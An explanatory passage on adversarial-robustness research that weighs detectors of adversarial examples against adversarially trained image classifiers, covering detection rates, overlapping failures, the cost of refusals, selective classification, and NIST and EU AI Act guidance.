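Klingner and colleagues didn't test their detector on a more robust network, and their argument depends on attacks on such a network being equally easy to flag. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues found a case where attacks on a more robust network were harder to flag.

Their detector comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, adding half of each of the four nearest and subtracting a quarter of each corner. In a flat patch of value 100, the prediction is 100, so a pixel that an attacker has raised to 108 differs from the prediction by 8. The detector averages these differences over the image to get a score, giving smooth areas more weight. The threshold is the highest score among 50,000 clean MNIST digits, and the detector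 raised no false alarms on the test digits.

Schöttle and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinary classifier and against one that other researchers had adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the detection rates.

| Attack budget | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 53% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
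| Adversarially trained classifier | 0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5% | 32% | 85% | 99.9% |

At a budget of 0.3, the detector caught every attack on the ordinary classifier but almost none on the adversarially trained one. Schöttle and colleagues explain that attacks on the adversarially trained classifier change more pixels in a uniform way, so each pixel stays closer to the value predicted from its neighbours. Adversarial training forces the attacker to make larger changes, which are usually easier to flag, but it may also make changes of a given size harder to flag.

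The combination still worked well in this test. The detector began to catch attacks at about the budget where the trained classifier began to fail, and the combined accuracy never fell below 96%. But the attacks did not target the detector, and the detector probably relies on the perfectly smooth black background of MNIST digits. The researchers also write that the detector separates clean and altered digits perfectly above a budget of 0.31, but their table lists a detection rate of 14% at 0.33.

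### Three premises

The argument for combining the two defences rests on three premises:

1. The detector and the robust model fail on different inputs.
2. A detector leaves the answers to accepted inputs unchanged, while adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.
3. A refused input has somewhere to go, such as a person or a second check.

Combining a detector with a more robust model would protect no better than the stronger of the two if both failed on the same inputs. A user might also prefer a model that is sometimes wrong if nothing further is done with the inputs the detector refuses.

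### How much the failures overlap

Yun and colleagues added a detector to three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested the detector, the classifiers and the combination under attack. The detector checks a classifier's inner layers and its sensitivity to slight transformations. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Classifier alone: robust accuracy | All altered images flagged | Classifier and detector: robust accuracy with detection | Images that fooled the classifier: share flagged |
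|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 76% |
| 12.7% | 63.7% | 74.6% | 71% |
| 55.9% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 62% |

The detector improved all three systems, even the strongest one, where the share of successful attacks fell from 44% to 17%. But the more robust the classifier was, the smaller the share of its errors that the detector caught. For the strongest classifier, the detector flagged 82% of the altered images that the classifier got right and only 62% of those it got wrong. Because the two defences' failures overlap, the combination stopped 83% of attacks instead of the 88% expected if they were independent. The experiment covered three models and one detector, and Yun and colleagues don't give its FPR.

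In another experiment, the classifier and the detector were attacked together at a budget of 8/255, counting only images that the classifier got right before the attack. At a 5% false positive rate, the ordinary classifier with the detector withstood 21% to 23% of the attacks, depending on how much weight the attacker gave to the detector. An adversarially trained classifier with the same detector withstood 93%.

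This result suggests that a detector can't replace a robust model, because an ordinary classifier has almost no protection against the attacks the detector misses. But the 93% doesn't show how much the detector contributed, because the experiment has no result for the robust classifier alone. Raising the FPR from 5% to 50% added only about three or four percentage points. Either the detector gave most of the successful attacks very high scores, although the attacker was trying to lower them, or the classifier resisted most attacks by itself. The second explanation would be surprising, because the best classifier in RobustBench withstands only about 79% of attacks on the images it normally gets right. The attack may have been optimized too heavily to evade the detector.

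*Shapes are not enough* (2026) compares a detector with adversarial training on tabular data from particle physics. Attacks fooled the unprotected model about 70% of the time. Adversarial training reduced this rate considerably, and a detector reduced it further, to between 5% and 8%. The attacks came from other copies of the model, so they were not designed to evade the detector.

### Clean accuracy and the cost of refusals

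Yun and colleagues' ordinary classifier is right on 92.5% of clean images. With their detector set to refuse 5% of clean images (a 5% FPR), the system classifies 88.7% of all clean images correctly. It is right on 93.4% of the images it accepts, slightly more than the classifier alone, because the detector also refuses some images that the classifier would have got wrong. So the premise holds for accepted images, but refusals reduce the share of all clean images that the system classifies correctly.

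Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier allows a rough comparison with adversarial training because it started as a copy of their classifier. The training lowered its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about eight points, while adding it to the unchanged classifier as a detector lowers accuracy by at most about six. The two options therefore produce similar numbers of correct answers, but adversarial training replaces the lost ones with wrong answers that users can't recognize, while the detector mostly replaces them with refusals, which users can see. The detector's advantage shrinks with better adversarial training, since RobustBench's best classifier is about as accurate on clean images as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's ordinary one.

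Whether a detector is worth using depends on how common attacks are. At a 1% FPR, Yun and colleagues' detector cut the share of correctly answered clean images from 92.49% to 91.77%, but raised robust accuracy against the fast gradient sign attack from 25.75% to 71.43%. If a service received a million inputs a day and 100 were attacks, the detector would refuse about 7,200 clean inputs that the classifier would have got right and stop about 46 attacks that would have succeeded. This is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 160 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

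### Where refused inputs go

Zhang and colleagues list a way to handle refused inputs in each of three applications. A person can review an image uploaded to a website, a face-recognition gate can ask for a second proof of identity, and a self-driving car can come to a safe stop, though it can't do so every second. These options make a refusal less disruptive, but each can handle only a limited number of refusals.

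Another option is to correct the flagged input. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a method that attacks a flagged image again to push it back across the decision boundary to its original label. The same step gives a clean image a wrong label. The method uses A2D as its detector, which wrongly flagged 13% to 14% of clean CIFAR-10 images in the paper's tests. If a person reviewed the flagged images, these false alarms would only take up time, but correcting the images automatically turns them into unnoticed errors.

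An attacker may also want the system to refuse inputs. Someone who wants to block a face-recognition gate or stop a car only has to set off the detector, which is much easier than fooling the classifier and needs no knowledge of the model. In Klingner and colleagues' tests, random noise of size 8 set off the detector on 96% to 100% of frames. Yun and colleagues set their threshold for a 5% FPR, but it flagged 79% of pixelated images and 35% of noisy ones. Resetting the threshold on images of the same kind brought both rates back to about 5%. That helps with a poor camera, but an attacker can choose a different kind of damage.

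Robust accuracy with detection doesn't measure this risk, because it counts every flagged attack as a success for the defender. A more robust model helps here, since a defender who relies less on the detector can set its threshold higher and refuse fewer inputs. Adversarial training can also reduce false alarms directly, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' detector, where they fell from 93.6% to 32.2%.

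### Models trained to refuse

A single model can also do both jobs by refusing inputs when it is uncertain, which is called selective classification. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested how well adversarially trained classifiers do this on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255.

One study measured how many attacked images a model can answer if at most 5% of its answers may be wrong. Models trained with three strong methods could answer only 18%, 23% and 26%. Without refusals, the same kinds of model classify 50% to 55% of attacked images correctly, so the 5% limit makes them refuse more than half of the images they would have got right. AutoAttack tries only to change the predicted label, so an attacker who also tried to make the model confident in the wrong label could do more damage.

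Refusals didn't reliably improve with higher robust accuracy. IKL-AT, a newer method, had a higher average accuracy on clean and attacked images than standard adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but its uncertainty predicted wrong answers slightly less well.

Sournac and colleagues therefore train the uncertainty as well. Their network assigns each class a non-negative amount of evidence. The probability of a class is its evidence plus one, divided by the sum of these values over all classes. With ten classes, evidence of 90 for "cat" and none for the others gives "cat" a probability of 91/100, or 91%. If the evidence for "cat" is only 10, its probability is 11/20, or 55%, and the model may refuse to answer. During training, an attacker changes each image to shift the evidence as far as possible, and the network learns to keep the evidence stable.

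With the simplest form of data augmentation, the new model was right on 88.2% of clean images, compared with 84.9% for TRADES-AWP, one of the strongest earlier methods. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same, at 55.4% and 55.9%. Averaged over all refusal thresholds, the new model wrongly answered 10.7% of attacked images, compared with 11.3% for TRADES-AWP. Most of the gain is therefore on clean images. The tests used AutoAttack and PGD, which don't try to keep the model's uncertainty low.

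### Official guidance and law

In the 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence that have held up against adversarial examples, and detection is not one of them. The three are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Citing Carlini and Wagner's evasion of ten detectors and Tramèr's result, they conclude that detecting adversarial examples is about as challenging as building other defences. They also warn that the three recommended defences trade accuracy for robustness and take extra computation.

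The EU AI Act of 2024 treats detection as one measure among several. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent and detect attacks, respond to them and control their effects, and the article explicitly names adversarial examples among these attacks. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum FPR, so a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs and one that flags 0.1% could both count as a detection measure.

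The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 15 doesn't cover every system discussed here. The Act classes models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to driving systems like the one Klingner and colleagues studied.
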